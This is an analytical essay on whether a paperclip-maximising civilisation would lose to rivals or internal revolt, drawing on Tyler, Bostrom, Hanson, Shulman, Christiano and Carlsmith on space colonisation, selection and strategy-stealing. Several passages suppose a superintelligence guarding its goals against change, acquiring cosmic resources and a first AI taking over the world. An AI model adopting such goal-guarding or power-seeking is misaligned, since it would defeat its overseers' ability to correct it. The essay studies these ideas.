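# Whether a Civilisation with One Arbitrary Goal Would Lose to Rivals or to Internal Revolt

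## What is the claim that an arbitrary goal is a handicap?

A paperclip maximiser is a hypothetical agent, usually an artificial intelligence, whose only aim is to maximise the number of paperclips. Writers on AI use it as the standard example of a powerful mind with a goal that humans would find worthless, and they mostly discuss the danger to the people who build it. A smaller debate is about whether this goal would make a civilisation weaker, against rivals and against internal revolt, than one that wanted only to survive and grow. A paperclip-making civilisation that spread over many star systems might meet alien civilisations with other goals. It would also have to act through colonies, probes and copies of itself, any of which could stop cooperating.

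Tim Tyler argued in *Handicapped Superintelligence* that an arbitrary goal would probably handicap a civilisation. His essay, the text of a short talk, is mostly about the goal of looking after humans rather than making paperclips. Others had proposed that people secure the future of the species by building superintelligent machines (machines far more capable than any human) that have to obey them. Tyler thought that, in the very long run, depending on machines that must look after humans could become a handicap for a civilisation.

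A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes by how much an agent wants them. Tyler thinks we can describe living things as if they had one, and that the best description refers to entropy, because organisms seek out usable energy and run it down. He calls this nature's, or "God's", utility function. He accepts that engineers could give a machine practically any utility function, and that a single agent with enough power could then impose its own standard of fitness on everything that develops under it, so even an arbitrary goal could govern a whole civilisation. But he argues that almost any departure from nature's utility function is likely to be a competitive weakness. Aliens may exist whose goals depart from it less, and if two powerful agents with incompatible goals meet, one would probably "competitively exclude" the other. The phrase comes from ecology, where two species that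 live off the same limited resource cannot share it indefinitely and the slightly better competitor ends up with all of it.

Tyler says that caring about humans can weaken an agent because an enemy can attack it through its attachments, as a villain does with Superman. He also thinks that depending on humans could slow evolutionary progress, and that humans travel badly in space, so a civilisation that keeps them around will tend to stay on its home planet, where a large meteorite could destroy it. The space travel problem doesn't apply to a paperclip maximiser, which would have good reason to leave its planet because most of the metal is elsewhere. It also applies only to biological humans, as Tyler clarified when a reader objected that future people need not live on planets or run on neurons. Tyler makes the general claim that nearly every goal of this sort puts its owner at a disadvantage,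 but he writes only that it "seems obvious" and does not estimate how large the disadvantage is.

Tyler was more careful about the conclusion. He wrote that there are reasons to expect arbitrarily chosen goals to be fairly stable over time, and that a system with such a goal might be secure enough to avoid fragmentation and internal rebellion. He also wrote that an encounter with aliens is unlikely any time soon, though it may well happen eventually, and that nobody knows exactly what would follow if two superintelligent agents with different goals met. The concession about rebellion is the most important, because it means his case rests on the threat from outside. Anyone who expects a paperclip civilisation to fall to internal revolt needs a different argument.

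### Possible goals and goals that last

Tyler's claim is about final goals, which are things an agent wants for their own sake. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it helps with a final goal, as energy, security and knowledge usually do. Many writers use "terminal" for "final" and "values" for "goals". *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives the example of driving to the supermarket for chocolate. People do not usually make the drive if they know that the chocolate is gone, because the drive is a means of getting it.

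In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) set out two theses that frame the debate. One, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means, which an agent can apply to counting the grains of sand on a beach as readily as to any other goal. He allows some exceptions. A very simple mind may lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

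The thesis is about which agents are possible. Bostrom adds that it does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligence some chosen goal, and nothing in it bears on how long such an agent would last among rivals. An antelope with no fear of lions is possible too. Tyler therefore has no quarrel with orthogonality. He also thinks that engineers could build a machine with practically any goal, and in exchanges with readers he asked who would build a paperclip maximiser, and why, and how long it would last in the wild. (The philosopher Nick Land makes the stronger claim that a very intelligent agent would not keep such a goal at all.)

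Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same instrumental goals, because those help with almost anything. He lists the agent's own survival, the preservation of its final goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Bostrom argues that even a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet would have reason to harvest the rest of the cosmos, since it could use the surplus to build computers that plan better for the planet and stronger defences around it. This would take few resources to start, because a single self-reproducing probe could begin the colonisation of a large part of the observable universe if nobody else lived there.

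This is awkward for Tyler, because if a paperclip maximiser wants energy, defences and knowledge as much as anyone does, it is unclear how its goal handicaps it while it is still competing. It would also guard its goal against change, because a future self that no longer cared about paperclips would make fewer of them. But Tyler's argument could still hold, because Bostrom adds a caveat about the situation it addresses. When an agent is unsure whether other superintelligences exist, strategic considerations complicate its instrumental reasons in ways that "we do not currently fully comprehend", and a latecomer may find that competitors have already taken everything within reach.

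### Survival and growth as ends in themselves

An agent without the handicap would want survival, resources and the rest for their own sake. Tyler, Richard Hollerith and a contributor writing as Roko each described something like this in the same circle of online discussions. The three ideas are similar, and some readers treated them as the same, but they rest on different reasons.

Tyler called a superintelligence "healthy" if it values only its genes, and "handicapped" if it values anything else, such as paperclips or gold atoms. A handicapped agent still looks after its genes, though perhaps only as a means. By a gene he meant any small chunk of heritable information, so a machine can have genes too. He reasoned that information which persists for a very long time does so through copying. In a paperclip maximiser, the instructions for making paperclips would be part of the heritable information,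 while the paperclips would be more like an organism's body. Tyler's scheme classes the paperclip maximiser as handicapped but a mindless super-cockroach that fills the universe with its DNA as healthy. Some of his readers wanted to put the two in one category, since humans would see little worth in either.

One reader raised a problem that Tyler's replies did not resolve. If each healthy agent values its own genes, and those genes differ, healthy agents have different utility functions. Nature's utility function is then a family of goals with the same form, and two healthy agents may be as much rivals to each other as to a paperclip maker.

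Hollerith, whom Tyler cites, called deviations from the most fundamental goal "moral contaminants" and the uncontaminated goal "goal system zero". In his explanation, an agent with this goal pursues, as ends in themselves, the steps that agents with very different goals would take first. For example, an agent that wants as many novel experiences as possible and one that wants as many gold atoms as possible would both begin by securing electricity and learning to rewrite their own source code. They would survey the other agents nearby, work out what those agents want and how strongly they could compete, and negotiate where possible to avoid outcomes that leave the parties worse off overall. They would also test and extend their understanding of physics.

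Hollerith denied that the usefulness of goal system zero was a good reason to value it for its own sake. He thought that the greatest evil was squandering potential, and that a billion galaxies devoted to fun would be squandered. He also wanted to apply Occam's razor, the preference for the simpler of two otherwise equal theories, to final goals as well as beliefs, which counts against having many final goals. A critic named Carl pointed out that almost any agent has an instrumental reason to avoid becoming a follower of goal system zero. Hollerith answered that the same is true of almost every other goal, and that a well-engineered intelligence would be extremely unlikely to change its final goal anyway. On his own view, then, the paperclip maximiser would probably keep its goal, which counts in its favour. He later wrote of his loyalty to goal system zero in the past tense.

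*Invisible Frameworks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) summarises Roko's proposal that people ought to adopt as final goals whatever a large majority of agents would pursue as instrumental goals. Roko called these "universal instrumental values" and thought them more objective than ordinary human morality. Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, replied that no action appeals to every possible mind, and that someone who turns means into ends has lost track of the purpose. For example, every intelligent agent finds travel useful, so by Roko's rule people should drive around with no destination. Marcello, a commenter, objected that destroying all agents with different goals would seem to have instrumental value too. Another commenter thought this ignored how many resources such a war would consume. Roko eventually conceded that the criticism was largely correct, because the wish for a universal morality is itself only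 a preference that one could reject.

Tyler was predicting which agents win. Hollerith and Roko were recommending a goal. Roko recommended it because most agents already want it as a means to other ends, while Hollerith gave reasons that he kept separate from its usefulness. Yudkowsky's objections count against Roko's recommendation but not against Tyler's prediction, since an agent with a pointless goal may still beat everyone else. The views also differ on whose power counts. Tyler's healthy agent cares about its own heritable information, whereas a follower of goal system zero cares about the capabilities of whatever matter it controls. While Hollerith held that view, he placed no value on his own life beyond its usefulness to that end.

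### The argument in four steps

A pure expander is a civilisation whose only final goal is its own survival and growth. A single-goal civilisation has one arbitrary final goal other than growth, such as making paperclips. A plural-valued civilisation has several final goals and trades them off against each other, as human societies do with values such as comfort, justice and knowledge. Any final goal beyond survival and growth is an added value. Single-goal and plural-valued civilisations both have at least one, and this matters more to the question of who survives than the differences between them. Tyler compares the pure expander with either of them. He does not rank paperclips against human values, and by his standard a society that cares for its members is handicapped just as one that cares for paperclips is.

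Put as premises, the argument runs:

1. An added value costs something: a civilisation that has one spends matter, energy, time or attention on it, or takes risks for it, where a pure expander would not.
2. The cost lowers the civilisation's competitive strength relative to a pure expander.
3. Stronger rivals arise sooner or later, either outside, as aliens with fewer added values, or inside, as parts of the civilisation that stop serving the added value and pursue their own growth.
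4. When the two sides compete, the stronger eliminates the weaker.

The argument depends on all four premises. If they hold, single-goal and plural-valued civilisations both disappear in the long run, and pure expanders take over what they had.

Pursuing an added goal plausibly takes resources, since making paperclips uses up metal. Merely having a goal can take resources too. Bostrom points out that if part of an agent's utility function takes a lot of resources to store or process, and that part will hardly ever make a difference, the agent has an instrumental reason to discard it. This burden would presumably be greater for a civilisation with many goals than for one whose utility function is a count of paperclips.

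It is less clear that the resources an arbitrary goal uses would make a civilisation weaker than its rivals. A civilisation that puts off making paperclips until its rivals are gone diverts no resources to them during the contest. And a small disadvantage may not decide a contest in which one side starts with far more territory. Readers made a similar objection to Tyler, saying that the first superintelligence would have an enormous advantage whatever its goals. He agreed that the first AI might in effect take over the world, but he thought it could lose its lead, since Google was not the first search engine and Microsoft was not the first maker of operating systems. In those examples the leaders lost to better products, which doesn't show whether a difference in final goals would be enough to overturn a lead.

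Whether a civilisation has rivals depends on facts about the universe and on how firmly it controls its own parts. If one decision-making order controls everything within reach (a singleton), there may be no rival to lose to. Where rivals do exist, they might not eliminate weaker civilisations. Hollerith's own list of opening moves includes negotiation, so even an agent that wants only capability might leave a weaker neighbour alone if fighting would use more resources than it gained.

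The opposite suspicion is that an agent with only one aim is weaker. Bostrom observes that an agent may miss good deals if potential partners cannot trust it to keep its side of a bargain. To make its promises credible, it might adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal and let others verify that it has this goal. A pure expander that did this would gain partners by adding a value. On this view, the premise that added values are a net disadvantage is false for at least some of them.

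Hollerith suggested that people trust someone with many final goals more than someone with few. A person who refuses meat for the sake of a chicken he has never met, for example, seems likely to treat his friends scrupulously. Hollerith found that admitting he valued friendship only as a means "handicaps me in the eyes of prospective friends". He offered this as a hypothesis about a human bias, and it may not apply to agents that can inspect each other's goals directly. If it does, civilisations with many final goals would have an advantage over both pure expanders and paperclip makers, because a love of paperclips gives a potential ally no reason to expect fair treatment.

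## How much growth does a civilisation lose by wanting something besides growth?

A civilisation that makes paperclips has less left over for growth. Suppose a pure expander puts its whole surplus into new mines, power plants and probes, and grows by 2% a year. If growth is proportional to reinvestment, a paperclip maker of the same size that spends a twentieth of its surplus on paperclips would grow by 1.9% a year. After a century the pure expander is about 10% larger. After 1,000 years it is about 2.7 times as large, and after 10,000 years about 18,000 times as large. A civilisation with many values that spends a twentieth of its surplus on art or on care for the old falls behind at the same rate.

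This example is the simplest case for the premise that wanting something besides growth slows a civilisation's growth. It assumes that the paperclip maker puts resources into paperclips throughout the race and that both civilisations grow exponentially until the race ends, and both assumptions are unlikely.

### Growing first and making paperclips later

A paperclip maximiser need not make any paperclips while it has rivals. If it cares only about the eventual number, a tonne of steel used to build a mine today can become many tonnes of paperclips later. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* (Buhler, 2023) calls this the convergent preemptive colonization argument. Agents with very different goals may all colonise space first, to avoid falling behind, and pursue those goals afterwards. Until then they would grow about as fast as a civilisation that wanted only to expand.

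Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on time preference, which is how much less an agent values something because it comes later. If resources grow by 2% a year, the steel for 100 paperclips today becomes the steel for 102 next year. An agent that values next year's paperclips 1% less than this year's should wait, and one that values them 5% less should not. Danger has the same effect as impatience. A perfectly patient paperclip maker with a 3% chance each year of losing everything it hasn't yet turned into paperclips should start at once, because 97% of 102 is less than 100. (This supposes that whoever defeats it doesn't melt down the paperclips it has already made.)

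A civilisation's patience is separate from its final goal, so a fair comparison has to assume both sides are equally patient. A pure expander that preferred a little growth now to much more later might do too little research or launch its probes too early, and a patient paperclip maker could beat it.

A perfectly patient civilisation might never make a paperclip, because while growth continues, it could always make more later by waiting another year. In practice it would run out of new territory, and growth would slow enough for it to start making them.

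Some added values can't be postponed like this. Buhler's example is agents that dislike directly causing "space pollution", who would probably colonise less, or less efficiently, than agents that value spreading for its own sake. One of Buhler's readers imagined a civilisation that had to cover half its planets with computer chips to reach the most advanced technology, but held that doing so was always wrong. It could not expand now and honour its values later, because the expansion itself would violate them. A civilisation with many values is more likely to have such scruples than one that values only paperclips, which would cover the planets with chips if that eventually led to more paperclips. In this respect, the paperclip maker is more like the pure expander than a human-like society is.

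### When growth means territory

Exponential growth can't go on for 10,000 years. At 2% a year, an economy would multiply by about 10⁸⁶, and the observable universe contains only around 10⁸⁰ atoms. Once a civilisation has used what is nearby, it can grow only by reaching new matter, and it can't travel faster than light. Its territory is then at best a sphere whose radius grows in proportion to time, so its volume grows with the cube of time.

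Geometry makes a small handicap much less serious for civilisations whose territories never touch. If one expands 1% more slowly than the other, its sphere has about 3% less volume, and that ratio is the same after a billion years as after a million. A civilisation would have to expand at only 79% of the faster one's speed to end up with half its volume, according to the economist Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998).

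The loss is much worse on a shared frontier. If two lineages of colonists set out side by side in the same direction, the faster one reaches every new star first. The slower lineage keeps what it holds but gains nothing more, however small the difference in speed.

Most cases lie between these extremes, and which one they resemble depends on how far apart the rivals start. Suppose two civilisations start at the same moment in a space that is not expanding, and each keeps whatever it reaches first. If one is 1% slower, its final territory is a sphere with a radius of about 50 times the original distance between them, and the faster civilisation gets everything outside. For neighbours 10 light years apart, that radius is about 500 light years, a small part of one galaxy. For civilisations a billion light years apart, it is about 50 billion light years. *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) puts the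 limit of what anyone starting here could ever reach at roughly 15 billion light years, because the expansion of the universe carries more distant galaxies away too fast. So a civilisation that is 1% slower would lose little to distant aliens, but it could lose nearly all new territory to a breakaway colony at a nearby star.

A head start can make up for a slower probe. Sandberg calculates that over a billion light years, at close to the speed of light, a speed gain of one part in a billion makes up for launching one year later. By the same formula, a paperclip maker with probes 1% slower than its rival's would need to launch about ten million years earlier to win a race over that distance.

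Resources at launch also matter. In Sandberg's model, two groups launch together and can see each other's plans. The group with more resources can send faster probes of the same mass to the same places, so it arrives first everywhere. A paperclip maker that had used even a twentieth of its resources on paperclips before launch would lose everywhere to an otherwise equal expander. But the result depends on resources rather than goals, so a paperclip maker that delayed making paperclips until after launch and had a slightly richer home territory would win everywhere.

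The speed advantage shrinks as probes approach the speed of light. Sandberg supposes that a civilisation makes a fraction *f* of its launch budget into probes and converts the rest into energy to accelerate them. Their speed, as a share of the speed of light, is then √(1 − *f*²). Probes travel at 87% of the speed of light if they take up half the budget, 99.5% if they take up a tenth, and 99.995% if they take up a hundredth. That last tenfold cut in probe mass raises the speed by only about half a percent. Once both sides reach the practical limit, neither has an advantage in speed. Another of Buhler's readers similarly argued that with good enough propulsion, a mildly expansionist civilisation would spread almost as fast as an extremely expansionist one. Dust in space and the fuel needed for braking may lower the practical limit, but they would slow both sides.

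### Hanson's burning frontier

Hanson gives the most detailed argument that colonists on a shared frontier would have nothing to spare. In his model, colonists travel in "seeds" between "oases", such as stars. A colony grows at its oasis for a while and then uses its resources to launch more seeds. Each colony chooses how long to stay, how fast and how far to send its seeds, and how well to protect them.

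Let *R* be the resources of the colony after it has paid for its launching equipment, *C* the cost of a seed, and *A* the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the trip. The number of seeds it can expect to deliver is

*G* = *R* / (*C* × *A*).

At the front of the wave nearly every oasis is empty, so each seed that survives the flight can found a colony. If *G* were greater than 1 there, the colonists would multiply while keeping up with the front. Some of them could then launch a little earlier or fly a little further. They would have fewer surviving seeds but would pull ahead, and their descendants would become the new front. This continues until *G* equals 1, when on average one seed per colony survives to found another. A colony that then spent any resources on paperclips would push its *G* below 1, and its line would have to slow down or die out.

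The pressure also affects colonists behind the front. Those who fall behind by bad luck inherit their ancestors' preferences, so they hurry to catch up instead of settling down to build anything lasting. They use whatever supports fast growth and leave the rest. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and mostly spares the slow-burning trunks. He thought it might explain why the space around the Earth looks unused even if colonists once passed through. In *The Great Filter* he wrote more generally that colonists who travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to reproduce end up outnumbered.

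The result depends on strong assumptions about control. Hanson supposes that colonists' values vary or can mutate, that colonies are free to act on them, and that the wave travels far enough for selection to shape those values before it meets another wave. He also supposes that nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so the first seed to land gets the oasis, and he leaves out differences in the resources needed to defend it. If colonists could own distant stars before reaching them, they would have much less reason to race.

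In *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), an email exchange with Wei Dai, Hanson explained why he thought such ownership would be hard to enforce against seeds travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. Property rights would have an effect only by slowing colonisation, and anyone who slipped ahead of the slower wave would be hard to catch, because the resources needed to catch them grow roughly exponentially with their lead. Dai answered that the enforcers would have to be other colonists in the same area. Dai later asked whether the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders between competing regions, leaving their interiors relatively untouched. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for very long, but said one would have to work out a model to know.

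A single-goal civilisation that keeps control of its colonies is therefore outside the model. Hanson (2008) later wrote that our descendants' behaviour on the frontier depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era, and that selection determines it where they don't coordinate. Sandberg adds that the colonists in Hanson's model make many short hops, so selection acts over many generations. A civilisation that sent probes directly to distant galaxies would have few generations, and its internal competition might favour other strategies.

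### Eudaimonians and Locusts

Hanson's front selects for what colonists do while they can still influence the race. Colonists could therefore compete as hard as anyone until they can no longer affect the front, and then do something else. The researcher Carl Shulman based his reply, *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012), on this possibility. He imagined two civilisations that begin colonising an otherwise empty universe at about the same time, from nearby starting points. The Locusts are pure expanders, and the Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich and happy lives. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts.

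Shulman first estimated how much carrying the goal itself would slow a probe. A self-reproducing probe has to carry an artificial intelligence, maps of the sky and technical knowledge, perhaps many exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Instructions to create happy lives later might add one part in a billion to that, and could be as short as an order to obey messages sent after the probe. Since engines, fuel and factories would weigh far more than the data storage, Shulman guessed that the instructions might slow a probe by one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind the Locusts by a hundredth of a light year, or about four days at the speed of light. Chance differences in the spacing of stars, or a collision with a meteorite, would matter more. These numbers are only illustrative, but a slowdown a hundred times larger would not change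 the result. Instructions for making paperclips would presumably be even shorter than those for creating happy lives.

Shulman accepted that even this penalty would eventually be decisive in an endless universe. After a trillion trillion light years, the Locusts would have surrounded the Eudaimonians and taken almost everything else. But the expansion of the universe ends the race after some billions of light years. By the geometry above, a one-in-a-trillion penalty between neighbours 10 light years apart would confine the slower side to a sphere about 5 trillion light years in radius, hundreds of times the radius of the region anyone could reach.

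Keeping resources instead of burning them is a more serious disadvantage. Locusts left behind the frontier would burn whatever they had for tiny gains. Shulman imagines them taking apart solar systems to build rockets with a one in 10 trillion chance of reaching the front, or turning clusters of galaxies into telescopes whose observations could help the colonists there go slightly faster. The Eudaimonians would also burn resources at first, wherever this won them more than it used up. The return falls as the universe fills, because there are fewer empty places left to win. The Eudaimonians would have no reason to burn the last oases, which have nothing beyond them, and could cut back well before reaching those.

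This helps them more than it might seem, because about half of a sphere's volume lies in the outermost fifth of its radius. A patient civilisation therefore reaches a large part of all the resources it will ever get late, when burning them would gain it little.

A civilisation also has to defend what it saves. Shulman pointed out that any attacker would have to cross interstellar distances. Sandberg argues that a civilisation able to turn matter into energy could threaten to destroy its resources before an invader could take them. The invader would then spend resources on the attack and gain none, so the threat should deter anyone who wants only resources. Shulman admitted to a reader that the need for defence might interfere with very slow plans, such as drawing energy from a star system over trillions of years. A civilisation under threat could still use its resources quickly, and a paperclip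 maker would lose little by doing so.

Hanson, commenting on Shulman's post, agreed that a civilisation which controlled a large share of the early frontier could end up with a large share of the unburned resources. It would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else and, before pursuing its other goal, wait until those resources were too far behind the frontier to affect the competition there. He added that this takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. This depends on the probes keeping their original goal through many rounds of copying, which he expected error-correcting codes to make far easier for machines than for living things. If the probes do keep it, a civilisation loses almost no growth by wanting something else as well, provided that the other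 goal can wait and doesn't limit how the civilisation expands.

### Burning a galaxy for a small gain in speed

Shulman's argument is weakest when the Eudaimonians must decide how much to burn. In a 2025 talk on whether good values can compete, the philosopher Carlsmith described a civilisation that arrives at a new galaxy and could burn it to reach the next one 1% faster. A locust would do so at once. A paperclip maker would rather turn the galaxy into paperclips, and a plural-valued civilisation would also have other uses for it. Either civilisation falls behind if it refuses to burn the galaxy, but may have little left to use if it keeps burning galaxies to keep up.

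A paperclip maker and a plural-valued civilisation competing with each other would both be better off if they went more slowly, because both would have more galaxies left at the end. They can agree to stop burning through resources, provided that each can trust or check the other. Carlsmith thinks that better technology may make such agreements easier. A locust, which wants to consume resources as fast as possible, has no reason to agree. Carlsmith treats this as a possible failure of the strategy-stealing assumption, the idea that an agent can copy whatever a rival does to gain power.

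Carlsmith's locust example depends on a pure expander that wants to grow and consume as fast as possible, and so loses nothing by burning a galaxy. An agent that wants to survive and hold as much as it can, like the gene-preserving machines that Tyler called healthy, would have a reason to bargain, since an agreement would let it keep a galaxy that it would otherwise burn. Carlsmith conceded that his locust is "a little cheat-sy", because he had taken the outcome that everyone would hope to avoid by agreement and imagined an agent that wanted it for its own sake. He saw some hope in this, since the competitors that arise may not include such an agent.

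The example also requires that burning a galaxy produce a 1% gain, and Carlsmith said that this depends on physics in which he is not an expert. On Sandberg's idealised formula, a civilisation that devotes about 86% of its launch resources to energy reaches 99% of the speed of light, so using more could add little more than 1% to its speed. An earlier paper that Sandberg co-wrote found that a small fraction of one solar system would be enough to send probes to every reachable galaxy. If probes that need so few resources can travel nearly that fast, the locust gains almost nothing by burning its galaxy. If dust or braking keeps ordinary probes well below the speed of light, and using vastly more resources could overcome the problem, the locust's advantage could be real.

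One reader of the talk thought defence was about 80% likely to have the advantage over attack in space, and guessed that leaving locusts entirely unchecked would lose about 20% of the value of the future. The 20% covers everything locusts might do, including war and the race for speed.

### Selection within and between civilisations

Even a small handicap could matter if selection acted on it for long enough. Buhler's Grabby Values Selection Thesis is that some values favour expansion more than others, so the civilisations that control the most resources will tend to have the values that favour it most. Buhler thinks this is trivially true but is unsure how large the effect is. Shulman's argument is one reason to think it is small, though Buhler considers that argument "far from unassailable".

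Buhler separates selection between civilisations from selection within one. Between civilisations, those with more expansionist values get more territory. Within a civilisation, the members or factions with such values gradually gain control of more of its resources. Buhler thinks selection within a civilisation is far stronger if it has the chance to happen, because there is much more room for it. This is consistent with the geometry, since a civilisation that expands slightly slower than a distant rival loses little by it, while a lineage slightly slower than its neighbours loses much more. An early lock-in, which fixes goals before expansionist factions have had time to win, would leave only selection between civilisations.

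Buhler gives two reasons to expect selection within a civilisation to be stronger than it seems today. The first is that very advanced AI could make it faster. The second draws on Hanson's idea that people today live in a "dream time", rich enough to believe and value almost anything. Members of a civilisation devoted to colonising space might not have that freedom.

One commenter judged selection between civilisations "extremely weak" and selection within them "fairly weak". The commenter argued that strong selection needs many different agents competing over a long period, with the successful ones gaining influence or reproducing more. The commenter also thought that the people trying to control the most powerful AI seem more grasping than average, but not drastically so. Buhler answered that the relevant race has not begun, because nobody is colonising space yet. Once it begins, Buhler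 expects people who want to expand only if it is safe to lose to people who simply want to expand. Buhler also expects that if the cautious people joined the others' project to make it safer, they would slow it down and the others would gradually push them out.

Both could be right, because the commenter is judging the competition that exists now, while Buhler is describing an open-ended race between factions that nobody has stopped. A paperclip civilisation whose parts all shared one fixed goal would have no such factions, so there would be no selection between them. A plural-valued civilisation with no lock-in has factions from the start, and the members who care least about values other than growth would have an advantage whenever those values slowed expansion.

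In *Evaluating the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis*, Riché (2025) estimates that if humanity never colonised space, other civilisations would eventually take at least 84% of the resources it would have claimed. The estimate depends on a decision theory in which an agent counts the choices of its exact copies as its own. If the figure is roughly right, a civilisation that expands too slowly will usually lose territory to others.

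Riché also suggests that the civilisations which reach space may resemble each other more than people assume. Life forms, then species, then states, and finally companies and individuals would compete in contests where the winner takes nearly everything, and this would narrow down who gets to shape a colonising civilisation. Riché does not estimate how strong the effect of any of these contests is. If the effects are strong, the civilisations that meet in space will differ less in how eagerly they expand, so selection between them will have less variation to act on.

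## Which goals are a weakness in war?

A civilisation that keeps up in the race for territory may still have to fight for what it holds. Carlsmith imagines a paperclip maximiser competing with a utilitarian, an agent that wants as much happiness in the universe as possible. Both need energy, weapons and good information about the enemy, and the utilitarian can carry out any winning plan the paperclip maximiser has. They behave differently only at the end, when one makes paperclips and the other makes happy minds, so on this view neither goal is a weakness in war.

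This is the strategy-stealing assumption, named after an argument in game theory. In noughts and crosses, the second player can't have a strategy that always wins, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy as if playing second. The extra mark on the board would never hurt. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) applies the idea to people competing with an AI that doesn't share their goals. The assumption is that people can turn any good plan for shaping the far future into a plan for gaining flexible influence, meaning power they can decide later how to use. If that is right, a group that starts with 99% of the world's resources should expect to end up with about 99% of the influence.

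Christiano thought the most salient exception to this was alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. People who can't solve it can't copy a hostile AI's plans, because their own AIs would pursue other goals. He also accepted that people who care less than their rivals about the long term will have less influence over it, but he saw this as a one-time loss. For example, a civilisation that spent half its wealth on present comfort would enter a long contest with half the strength of an otherwise equal rival, but would then compete normally. Wei Dai replied that even a one-time loss could mean losing much of the potential value of the universe. Christiano's other exception was people who hand their resources to a badly aimed AI because it seems a good idea at the time.

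Dai also objected that an agent can copy only the strategies it understands. A machine that defers to its makers may also defer to their mistakes. Christiano answered that he meant a machine that acts on what its makers would want after reflection, which would include staying in control and gaining influence they could use later. An AI that is itself a paperclip maximiser has less of this problem, since it doesn't have to work out what anybody else wants.

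### Where copying a rival fails

Carlsmith thinks it is plainly false that all goals are equally competitive, and he does not read the assumption as claiming this. He suggests starting from one set of values and asking whether it has a disadvantage against particular rivals. He lists six ways it might, in addition to the case of the locusts that burn galaxies for speed.

A civilisation with a rule against lying, cheating and stealing can't copy a plan that requires them, however well the plan would work. This puts plural-valued civilisations with such rules at a disadvantage against a pure expander or a paperclip maximiser, which would lie whenever lying led to more paperclips. Carlsmith points out that the disadvantage disappears against a rival bound by similar rules.

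The winning strategy may also be bad in itself, for example because it involves suffering, exploitation or tyranny, as Carlsmith suggests. A plural-valued civilisation might then have to choose between losing the war and becoming the kind of society it was fighting against. The success of liberal economies and non-dictatorships over the past hundred years doesn't reassure Carlsmith, because that is a short period and very few of the possible political systems have been tried. Neither a pure expander nor a paperclip maximiser would object to tyranny. The nearest equivalent to this dilemma for a paperclip maximiser would be having to destroy most of the metal to win the war.

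Whether a civilisation's goals weaken it in war depends more on what it values than on how many values it has. A plural-valued civilisation that cares about fragile things, such as biological humans, has to use part of its strength to guard them. Paperclips are tough and easy to replace, and a pure expander can store copies of its heritable information in many places. But a civilisation whose one goal was to preserve a particular coral reef would have a weakness too, because its enemies would know exactly what to attack.

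A less cautious rival may have an advantage even if it makes mistakes by its own standards. One reader of Carlsmith's talk thought a race to launch space probes could disadvantage people who want to reflect before launching. A plural-valued civilisation has more to reflect on, because it must decide how to weigh its goals against each other. A paperclip maximiser can skip that step, but it is still vulnerable to reckless rivals. Suppose a new weapon has a 50% chance of destroying whoever develops it. A paperclip maximiser with a secure galaxy would probably not take the risk. If ten reckless civilisations take it, about five will survive and have the weapon. A careful pure expander would face the same problem.

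An agent that doesn't mind value drift, the unintended change of final goals over time, can save the resources others use to prevent it. The paperclip maximiser may be worse off here than a civilisation with many values. Successors that wanted to make staples would be useless to the maximiser, while the civilisation might accept some change in its descendants. The machines that Tyler called healthy would also have to check their copies, because each values its own heritable information. A rival would gain an advantage if it valued the growth of its descendants whatever they turned out to want. The size of that advantage depends on the resources needed for accurate copying, which Shulman expected to be small for machines.

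Finally, some values may be easier to spread by persuasion. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, considers ideas so persuasive that anyone who thinks about them is likely to adopt them and then resist further change. A civilisation with many values, whose members listen to arguments, could lose people to such an idea without a battle. A paperclip maximiser should be much harder to convert because it guards its goal against change, but it would probably win few converts itself. A pure expander's success in winning converts would depend on how attractive its rivals found growth as an end in itself.

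A paperclip maximiser therefore avoids most of these weaknesses, partly because paperclips are a convenient goal. It can make them later, they need little protection, and every solar system has metal to make them from. An audience member at Carlsmith's talk suggested a much less convenient goal, that of finding two inputs that produce the same output from a function designed to make this almost impossible. A civilisation with this goal might use its resources very differently from its rivals. Carlsmith agreed that the assumption doesn't cover every goal.

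### Attack through attachment

An enemy can hold hostage whatever a civilisation values. In Tyler's example from *Superman II*, this tactic could work even if the villain, Zod, were no stronger than Superman, because Zod loses little by hurting humans, while Superman cares a great deal whether they are hurt.

Forethought describes a similar case. Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice threatens to mistreat a large number of them unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice. People with good values may be less willing to make threats themselves, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carries out a threat. Forethought says it has not studied the subject in depth and that there is little public writing on it, partly because learning about threats can make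 people more likely to use them.

An enemy could threaten to melt down a paperclip maximiser's paperclips, but this gives the enemy less power than Zod had, for two reasons. First, a maximiser that waits until the end of the race to make paperclips has no stockpile to melt. It has mines, power plants and probes, which any civilisation would hate to lose. Second, the number of paperclips can't fall below zero, so nothing an enemy does can be worse for the maximiser than total defeat.

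A civilisation that cares about suffering has no such limit. An enemy could create new minds in order to torture them, and as Forethought notes, some bad things may take far fewer resources to produce than the good things that would make up for them. The threatened harm could then outweigh everything the civilisation owns, and it might surrender all of it to prevent the torture. Some single-goal civilisations would be just as exposed. For example, if a civilisation's only goal were a universe without staples, anyone able to make staples could extort it by threatening to do so.

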